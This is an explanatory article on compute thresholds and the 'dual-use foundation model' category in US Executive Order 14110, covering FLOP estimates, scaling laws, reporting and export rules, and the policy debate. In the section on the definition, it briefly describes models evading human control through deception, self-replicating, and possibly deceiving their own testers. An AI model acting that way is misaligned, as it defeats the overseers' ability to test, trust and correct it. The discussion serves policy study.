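# Compute thresholds and "dual-use foundation model" categories as legal stand-ins for AGI

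## What training compute measures and why lawmakers chose it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. A company that uses more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on duties that other developers do not have, such as telling a government about the model or testing it for dangerous abilities. The United States adopted a threshold in an October 2023 order, the European Union adopted one in a 2024 law, and other governments have since followed. The American order also introduced the legal category "dual-use foundation model", and the European law introduced "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT.

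Lawmakers were partly worried about the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but they mostly kept the term out of their laws. One reason is that there is no agreed test for AGI. Experts can disagree about whether a given model qualifies, and a legal duty that depended on the answer would leave developers unsure whether it applied to them and courts with no good way to decide. There was probably a political reason too. In 2023 nobody could point to an AGI, so an official who proposed a statute about one risked sounding speculative, whereas companies were already doing very large training runs.

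Narrower targets are also hard to define. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, looked for a legal definition of foundation models with capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They considered calling training data "broad" if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks, but thought this might be too vague for a regulation. They also considered letting an expert regulator keep a list of dangerous capabilities, but feared that the list would grow until it burdened harmless work. A rule that applies during development also has to identify a model before it is built, and they knew of no rigorous method for predicting whether a planned model would be dangerous.

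Lawmakers who can't directly measure what concerns them usually rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users stands in for a platform's effect on society. A proxy can produce false positives, which are harmless cases that the rule catches, and false negatives, which are dangerous cases that it misses. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better proxy.

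### Counting operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. This unit is easily confused with FLOP per second, which chip makers use to describe a processor's speed. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, which comes to about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week at that speed. The thresholds for models are based on the total, so using faster chips does not by itself bring a developer closer to them.

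For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total without any access to the chips:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the values inside the model that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens, which are words and pieces of words, in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explained the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When the model processes a token, each parameter is used in roughly 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations, which adds another 4.

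Take Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the models that Meta released for anyone to download in July 2024. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta gave its size as 405 billion parameters and its training text as 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reported the same total. The formula omits some operations, mainly those that relate each token to the ones before it, but by Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula these would add only about 4 percent here. Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At that rate, all 16,384 chips running without interruption would complete the training run in about 67 days.

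Because the formula multiplies N by D, a small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large model trained on little. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) derives this trade-off directly from the equation. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. Researchers usually count only these active parameters, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) does, so a model can have an enormous number of parameters but a fairly modest compute figure.

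Which operations belong in the total is more open to dispute. Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and sharpens particular skills. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They noted that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually took about 1 percent as much compute, and that so many downstream developers do it that measuring again each time would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A developer can therefore gain the equivalent of a much larger run from operations that add little to the total. To account for this, they would set the threshold with the finished product in mind, perhaps with a safety margin of about a factor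 of ten.

### What 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP amount to

Three thresholds recur in the laws: 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological data, and 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for general ones. The highest is a thousand times the lowest. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to pass 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that, as of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26.

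The cost of a training run is less certain than the number of operations it uses. Heim and Koessler put the chip time for a final training run at about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they called rather optimistic. At that price and the speed Meta got from its chips, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $125 million. Denain and Wu (2026) give a formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Their formula divides the FLOP by the number a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplies by the hourly price. With values from the middle of their ranges, a chip running at a quarter of its peak speed and costing $2.25 an hour, 10^26 FLOP comes to about $250 million. The ends of the ranges give $120 million and $560 million. Epoch AI found that estimates based on cloud rental are about twice as high,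 on average, as estimates for hardware the developer owns.

| Training compute | A model above that level | Approximate chip cost of the final run | Models above it, spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | GPT-3 | $70,000 to $250,000 | at least 324 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B | $7 million to $25 million | about 30 |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3 | $70 million to $250 million | 2 |

The last column will soon be out of date. Epoch AI expected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. A developer also needs more money than the cost column suggests. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over roughly comparable periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

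### From operations to abilities

None of this counting would help a regulator if compute had no connection with what a model can do. The evidence for a connection begins with scaling laws, regular relationships between the resources that go into training and the errors that a model makes. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, a number that is high when the model has given a low probability to the token that actually came next. When they spent compute in the most efficient way, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

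L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent is small, so loss falls reliably, but each improvement takes much more compute. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and a thousand times, the distance from the lowest line to the highest, lowers it by about 29 percent. Kaplan and colleagues also made models deeper or wider at a fixed size, and found that even a 40-fold change in proportions made only a slight difference. This result may be more useful to lawmakers, because a single compute figure could hardly serve as a measure if such design details mattered as much as scale.

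The curve is fitted to experiments, though, and its slope changes with the setting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models and adds a floor below which the loss does not fall. Loss also measures only a model's error in predicting the next word, while the worry is that the model will help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid.

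Scaling laws usually predict only loss, but when Meta planned Llama 3.1 405B, it wanted to forecast scores on particular tests. Its researchers trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and measured how compute affected the probability the models assigned to correct test answers. They then related that probability to the test score, also using older Llama 2 models. For ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast extrapolated over almost four orders of magnitude of compute and was only slightly too low. Compute can therefore predict a specific ability quite well, but Meta knew its own data and methods and already had a test for the ability. A regulator who wants to know at what scale models become useful to a bioterrorist has much less information.

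Some abilities change less predictably with scale than performance on science questions does. Anderljung and colleagues note that larger models did worse on some tasks, and that on others an ability seemed to appear abruptly as models grew. Some researchers attribute the abruptness to scoring, since progress in arithmetic looks sudden when answers are marked only right or wrong but smooth when they are scored by how close they came. Anderljung and colleagues reply that people often care about the all-or-nothing result, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows in advance which smooth measure would predict it. On either view, a regulator cannot tell from a FLOP count which abilities a model has.

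### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler grant most of this. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk because it correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, each imperfectly. They defend using it anyway because it meets a regulator's initial needs. Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training data can calculate the total in minutes. Developers normally do this before training starts because they need to plan runs that cost millions of dollars. A rule can therefore cover training as well as the finished model, for instance by requiring developers to protect the model from theft while they train it. A cloud provider can also verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. And because compute is expensive, a high enough threshold spares start-ups and university groups and applies to companies with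 the means to comply.

Heim and Koessler also argue that training compute is hard to game. A developer might tune a model to do badly on a test without removing the ability being tested, but a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker model. This holds only while the training method stays the same, because better methods reach a given ability with less compute. Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, argued in 2024 that thresholds could soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler distinguish such improvement from evasion and regard it as gradual progress that regulators can follow by updating the threshold. The distinction seems fair with regard to motives, but a dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a false negative in either case.

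The alternative to measuring compute is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do. Evaluations reveal more about danger, but nobody can run one before the model exists. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change the results substantially. If a model fails a test, that is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because the tester may not have found the way to bring it out.

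Heim and Koessler therefore support compute thresholds on the condition that cruder measures trigger lighter and more provisional duties. They argue that crossing a threshold should oblige a company to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, and that the results should determine which safeguards are required. Some precautions, such as tight security, can apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the model proves harmless. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all, since a biased hiring system does harm at any size.

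Under that condition, a false positive means some paperwork and testing for a company. False negatives are the more serious weakness, because a model that the filter misses never reaches the later tests. This defence also comes from a small group of researchers. Both authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, as did Markus Anderljung, who is listed first on the 2023 proposal. The two noted how little scholarly work existed on compute thresholds.

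*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) places the compute threshold within a larger scheme. Society ultimately cares about a risk threshold, which limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. An equivalent for AI might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage, but nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably.

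A capability threshold is easier to apply. It specifies an ability, such as giving workable instructions for obtaining a biological weapon, at which a company must add safeguards before going ahead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written such thresholds into their safety policies, but regulators had not adopted any. Koessler and colleagues advise regulators and companies to decide how much risk is tolerable, use that to work out which abilities would be too dangerous without safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests for those abilities. Compute should be used to identify which models need testing, not to decide whether a company may release one.

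### The idea reaches government in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, had authors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues described one simple option, which was to treat any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", as potentially dangerous. They estimated that such a training run would cost nearly $100 million or more. They did not recommend this option, and some of them preferred to define the frontier by whether a developer was trying to create new and broad capabilities.

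They also expected better algorithms to make models below the threshold more capable each year, so they suggested lowering it by formula, much as American law adjusts sums of money for inflation. They noted that one developer could release a model just under the threshold and another could train it further, past the threshold. Nobody is known to have trained a model on 10^26 FLOP at that time. The figure would therefore apply to the next generation of models, consistent with their aim of covering models that could be dangerous before anyone knew whether they were.

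On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the announcement notable for explicitly focusing on frontier models, the most capable of their time. The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limited promises about particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models to surpass. The think tank CNAS (2023) linked this scope to the argument of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper two of its staff had worked on. It also pointed out that the promises did not cover a new model only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently did not cover narrow systems either.

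The commitments contained no number and no method for deciding which of two models was more powerful, so each company had to judge for itself whether its next model counted. That was acceptable for a voluntary promise, but a binding duty needed a clearer test. Eight more companies joined in September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action and confirmed that an executive order was coming. President Biden signed the order at the end of October, and it used a threshold of 10^26 operations instead of a comparison between models.

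## Executive Order 14110 and the dual-use foundation model

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can use powers that Congress has already granted but cannot create new ones, and a later president can revoke it unilaterally. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register, covers subjects from civil rights to the government's own use of AI, and only a few clauses concern very capable general models. Section 3(k) defined a "dual-use foundation model". Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on such models and on the computing clusters that could train them.

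### The definition in section 3(k)

"Dual-use" is a term from export control, where it describes technologies with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. The order applied the term to AI models that met five conditions:

- The developer trained the model on broad data.
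- The model "generally uses self-supervision", which means that it learns from the data itself, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, and not from labels that people have added.
- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

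Most of the leading language models of 2023 met the conditions on breadth, size and self-supervision, so whether a model fit the definition depended mainly on the condition about dangerous tasks. That condition is also the hardest to apply, because the order did not specify how good a "high level" of performance is or how much work counts as an easy modification. The size condition is vague too, because "tens of billions" of parameters could start at ten billion or at twenty, and the order did not settle whether to count all the parameters of a mixture of experts or only the active ones.

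Under Executive Order 14110, a model counted as a dual-use foundation model even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from reaching its dangerous abilities. The classification therefore depended on what the model could do without those safeguards. Users sometimes find ways around them, and someone who steals the model can remove them.

The order gave three examples of dangerous tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in many kinds of targets. Or it might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

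In the examples about weapons and cyberattacks, a person does harm with the model's help. The example about evading human control does not specify who does the evading. It might cover a criminal who used a model to hide from investigators, but the more natural reading is that the model itself deceives the people who are supposed to oversee it. That is one of the central fears about AGI, and the order addresses it without using the term. A broad model that was good at deceiving its overseers would qualify even if it was poor at much else, and nobody would have to decide whether it was an AGI.

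A related worry is that a model could replicate itself or spread, and the reporting duties covered tests for this. But it is unclear how well testing can deal with either problem. *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI the day after the signing, pointed out that a system clever enough to deceive people in the outside world may also be able to deceive its testers. This is usually less of a problem in a weapons test, because the model has no part in judging the result.

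### The trigger in section 4.2(b)

A company planning a training run cannot know whether the resulting model will meet a definition based on abilities, so Section 4.2(b) used technical conditions to decide who had to report. It required the Secretary of Commerce to set these conditions for models and computing clusters, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

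The mention of integers closes a small gap, because computers can do some of a model's arithmetic with whole numbers and a rule that counted only floating-point operations would miss it. Heim and Koessler recommended the neutral word "operations" so that a threshold would stay valid if developers changed the type of arithmetic they use.

The order required reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". The word "potential" links the definition in Section 3(k) to the operation count that triggered reporting. The definition described the risks that concerned the government, and the count determined which companies had to report before anyone knew whether their models posed those risks.

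A model could meet section 3(k)'s definition of a dual-use foundation model without reaching the interim reporting trigger of 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer trained a model of 70 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the run would take about 6.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly one-fifteenth of the trigger. If the model proved to be good at helping novices make pathogens, it would meet the definition, but the interim trigger would not have required its developer to report it. Models near the bottom of the definition's size range were even further from the trigger. A developer with a model of 20 billion parameters would need more than 800 trillion tokens to reach it, over fifty times what Meta used.

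The trigger could also cover models outside the definition. It applied to "any model" above the compute threshold and did not mention broad data, parameters or dangerous tasks. If a company had used more than 10^26 operations to train a weather model, which is unlikely, the trigger would have produced a false positive. The only consequence would have been a report about a harmless model.

### Where 10^26 came from

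The number is not explained in the order, but part of its history is public. Jason Matheny was the president of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. On 19 April 2023 he testified to a Senate Armed Services subcommittee, and in his written statement he urged officials to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). That June he suggested to the House science committee that "large" might mean more than 1,000 AI chips for a cluster, more than 10^26 operations for a training run and more than 100 billion parameters for a model.

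Anderljung and colleagues used 10^26 FLOP as their example in July. They also suggested that a blanket exemption below about that level could reassure small companies and universities, whose models would probably add very little to the overall risk. By October the figure had been circulating for at least four months, though each time as an example.

RAND also helped with the order itself, although accounts differ on how much. In a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2024), Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, demanded an account from Matheny. Cruz cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz also objected to RAND's ties with AI companies, noting that Matheny was one of five members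 of the trust that oversees Anthropic. RAND's involvement plausibly explains how 10^26 reached the order, but it does not justify the number. Neither Matheny's testimony nor *Frontier AI Regulation* derives it from an estimate of when models become dangerous.

The threshold was a little above the level of existing models. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, but Understanding AI cited a rumoured figure of about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Heim and Koessler place the order among rules aimed at models "above the frontier". They argue that a regulator who chooses such a level should believe that no current model has worrying abilities, even after all the improvements developers can make after pre-training. The July 2023 commitments were based on a similar judgement.

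*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the training compute of notable models had been doubling about every six months. At that rate, the fivefold increase from GPT-4 to the order's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 14 months. It actually took nearly two years, from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to that of Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold.

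Understanding AI called the threshold arbitrary, which is right in the sense that the same reasoning would have supported 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26. A power of ten was mostly a convenient choice. But a threshold for reporting only had to separate the next generation of models from the current one. A rule that banned models or required a licence would need a much better reason for its number.

### What companies had to report

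The order required the companies it covered to tell the government about their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held a model's weights (its trained parameters) and how the company secured them. Finally, they had to report how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and often act as attackers would, and what the company had done to reduce the dangers they found.

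The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Unlike section 3(k), this list includes self-replication but omits deception and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

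As Heim and Koessler point out, the order required companies to report their red-team tests and security measures but not to carry out any, although a company with nothing to report would look irresponsible. Some early accounts, including the one in Understanding AI, overstated this requirement by describing the tests as mandatory. Section 4.2 also did not require government permission to train or release a model.

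The focus on information follows from the law that the president used, the Defense Production Act of 1950. This Korean War law helps the government make sure that industry can supply the country's defence. It allows the president to demand information for studies of what the industrial base can do. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, explained how AI fits this purpose. According to BIS, makers of aircraft, missile launchers, radar and security software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many American companies were building advanced models. It also needed to know whether those models were reliable enough for military use and well protected against cyberattacks. Finally, BIS argued that the government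 had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

The justification therefore treated these models largely as defence supplies, even though section 3(k) treated them as hazards. A Mercatus Center paper criticised the mismatch between the order's broad concern with "societal harms" and its reliance on a Cold War law about national defence. Understanding AI doubted that the invention of large language models was an emergency, and would have preferred Congress to act. It also noted that presidents of both parties had stretched the same law, Donald Trump for masks and ventilators in 2020 and Biden for baby formula in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists, in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, warned that a court might strike down this use of the act or that the next administration might drop the reporting duty. The government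 probably had a stronger case for requiring reports than it would have had for requiring licences, because the act expressly mentions gathering information.

Section 4.2(c) relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, to address foreign customers of American cloud companies. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model that might assist malicious cyber activity. The interim test required both more than 10^26 operations and a computing cluster above a certain size. *Cloud Wars* (Blue and Shankar, 2024) supported the general aim but called the compute threshold an arbitrary sign of malicious activity and said it ignored the alternatives to cloud computing. This criticism seems stronger here than against the duty on developers, because compute is correlated with what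 a model can do but is very weak evidence of what a customer intends. A hacker may also need only a much smaller model.

### The cluster trigger

The order also required reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. The interim trigger was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI. The machines had to be in a single data centre and connected, directly or through one another, by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. This figure is a speed, unlike the 10^26 total for models, and dividing one by the other gives a time:

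10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for that long, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40 percent of the maximum, which is about what Meta achieved with Llama 3.1 405B, the same run would take about 29 days. The cluster trigger thus covered facilities that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

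Such a facility was enormous by the standards of 2023. Reaching 10^20 operations per second would take about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips, at 312 trillion operations per second each, or about 100,000 of the newer H100s, which are about three times as fast at the same precision. Matheny had suggested a threshold of 1,000 chips. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for its largest Llama model provide about a sixth of the computing capacity that required reporting. At the speed Meta reported, they could still have completed 10^26 operations in about 177 days, and the developer would have had to report the resulting model but not the cluster.

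A company could also have stayed below the threshold by splitting its chips between two sites, though it would then have had to train over a slower connection or run separate jobs. A cluster above the threshold might never have been used to train a large model, since companies also use such clusters to answer customers' requests and run small experiments.

The order's reports on computing clusters could have helped officials check its reports on models. Anyone who knows a cluster's maximum speed can calculate the most computation it could have done in a given period, so officials might question a company that claimed to have trained only small models on a huge cluster. This check is weak because it gives only an upper limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the compute-based regimes it examined has an independent technical way to verify that reported training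 compute is accurate or that companies have disclosed all their runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warned of a security risk as well, because strategic and commercial details disclosed under the order could become a prime target for spies.

### Agencies put the category to work

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The companies' answers are confidential.

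Meanwhile, other parts of the department used the definition for work that depended little on the operation count. In July 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, published draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The voluntary guidance advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect it from theft, measure the risk, and manage it before release. It covered deliberate misuse, which fits the order's examples about weapons and cyberattacks better than it fits a model that escapes control.

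The order also asked for advice on dual-use foundation models whose weights anyone can download. Open weights are hard to fit into a reporting system, as Understanding AI noted at the start, because the order seemed to assume that one company would train a model, test it and keep its weights secret. Requiring everyone who modified an open model to test it again would heavily burden small companies and flood the government with paperwork, but without that requirement, people with bad intentions could modify a model without reporting anything.

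At the end of July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce agency responsible for the advice, reported too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against signs of danger, and be ready to act. The "dual-use" label thus did not determine what the government should do about a model.

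On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed turning its survey into a permanent reporting duty. A company would have to notify the bureau every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. The same would apply to large computing clusters. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. After a quarter with something to report, the company would have to confirm for each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce BIS Proposes Rule to Require Reporting from Companies* (2024) warned clients that failing to notify could lead to criminal prosecution.

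The BIS proposal kept the 10^26 trigger and left biological models to a separate survey. It would count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, which agrees with the factor of 6 in the usual formula for training compute. A company that counted the pair as one operation would have reported half as much compute. For clusters, the proposal would raise the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and drop the reference to a single data centre. It also specified that maximum computing speed should be measured "without sparsity". Chip makers often advertise a higher speed that assumes the chip can skip many zeros in the calculation, which doubles the figure on Nvidia's chips.

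The proposal was not entirely consistent about how the definition related to the trigger. BIS's introduction described the duty as applying to dual-use foundation models that met the technical conditions, so a model would have to pass both tests. The proposed regulation itself covered any AI training run above 10^26 operations. A company training a weather model above that threshold could perhaps have argued from the introduction that it was exempt, but the regulation's wording contradicted that reading.

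BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It noted that 10^26 operations "exceeds all or virtually all models in use". As more companies approached that level, BIS expected to update the conditions, which "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". This implies raising the threshold, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had suggested lowering it. As computing power grows and algorithms improve, a single threshold cannot both keep the number of companies manageable, which requires raising it, and keep the level of danger roughly constant, which requires lowering it.

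The last major document to use the category was the National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024. It made the AI Safety Institute private developers' main government contact for voluntary testing and asked the institute to try to test at least two frontier models before their release. The memorandum used "dual-use foundation model" for the institute's guidance to developers, but "frontier AI model" for the testing. It defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition included no compute threshold, so within a year of the order the same administration was also classifying models by performance.

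### The dispute over reporting

Much of the public criticism was about the threshold of 10^26 operations. *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), an Associated Press article carried by KSL, collected several views. Ben Horowitz, a venture capitalist, asked what would happen if curing cancer turned out to require a model of that size. He thought regulators wrongly assumed that only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such measures as a proxy for risk. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thought the measure had emerged in good faith but was already becoming obsolete as developers did more with smaller models. He also thought models with a much larger impact on society should meet a higher standard.

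Horowitz's example is a weak objection to the order, which would only have required a company about to cure cancer to send in reports. It would be a stronger objection to a rule that restricted large models. Jernite's point is harder to answer, because a dangerous smaller model would not have triggered a report. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety laws, conceded that the thresholds might not capture exactly what their supporters wanted. He still considered the operation count the best measure available and said this was a poor argument for governments to do nothing.

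*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar reply by distinguishing two kinds of regulation. A rule that stops companies from deploying certain models requires a careful cost-benefit analysis and a way to revise the criteria. If a rule only requires companies to register, a badly placed threshold mainly means that some of them do more paperwork than intended. BIS's own figures support this. It expected the new survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one employee.

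Cruz objected instead to the monitoring itself. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing, or even considering developing, an AI model, and he expected the safety reports to discourage innovation and protect established companies. The first claim overstates the order's reach, given the threshold and BIS's estimate of at most 15 companies. But his broader concern does not depend on that number. The order let the Secretary of Commerce change the technical conditions, so a later Secretary could have extended the duty to many more developers without a vote in Congress.

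Others wanted the reports to go further. *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (Chaudhry, 2024), the Future of Life Institute's response to BIS, asked for fuller quarterly reports on red-team results and safety practices, a confidential channel through which employees could contact the government, and a registry of large collections of chips. The last two would have helped with verification by giving officials information beyond what companies chose to disclose. The Federation of American Scientists was more concerned about what would happen after a report arrived. BIS would receive warnings of dangerous abilities, but it had not been assigned to coordinate the response and lacked the resources to do so.

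### From reports to export licences, and the end of the order

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned exports of advanced chips, but it also controlled the weights of what the Federal Register abstract calls "advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the parameters private. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the threshold was again 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a model above that threshold, unless one of the rule's exceptions applied.

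The 2023 order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the government could then look more closely before deciding whether to do more. Under the export rule, crossing the same threshold could prevent a company from sending its model to a data centre abroad. Heim and Koessler wanted the threshold to be a first filter, followed by closer testing. A licensing requirement based on the operation count skips most of that testing, although officials could still consider the particular model when a company applied for a licence.

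The rule left open-weight models uncontrolled and also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the strongest open one. There would be little point in stopping a foreign buyer from obtaining a model if the buyer could download a better one. The exemption also made the control partly self-updating, because each advance in open models would release some closed models from it. A fixed threshold would have covered more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projected that 81 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. But the exemption required judging which of two models was more powerful, and a compute threshold was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

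President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS never finalised the quarterly reporting rule. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), written early that year, reported no known model trained with more than 10^26 operations. xAI released Grok-3 in February. Since a model that size takes months to prepare and train, xAI was probably working on it while the order was in force, and the duty to report planned and current training may have applied. Any report would be confidential, so the public has almost no evidence of how well the main trigger worked.

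The export rule lasted a little longer. In January, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) advised companies to start preparing, arguing that the policy concerns behind the rule would continue to motivate Trump's officials. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. That month, BIS announced it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS promised a formal notice and, later, a replacement.

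## The lower threshold for models trained on biological data

Executive Order 14110 set a much lower reporting trigger, 10^23 operations, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data". Biological sequences are strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins, and a model can learn from them much as a language model learns from text. Researchers use such models to predict protein shapes, design new proteins and estimate the effects of mutations.

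The drafters did not explain the figure, but one possible reason is that a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered no known biological model. The largest at the time had used about 6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/160 of that amount.

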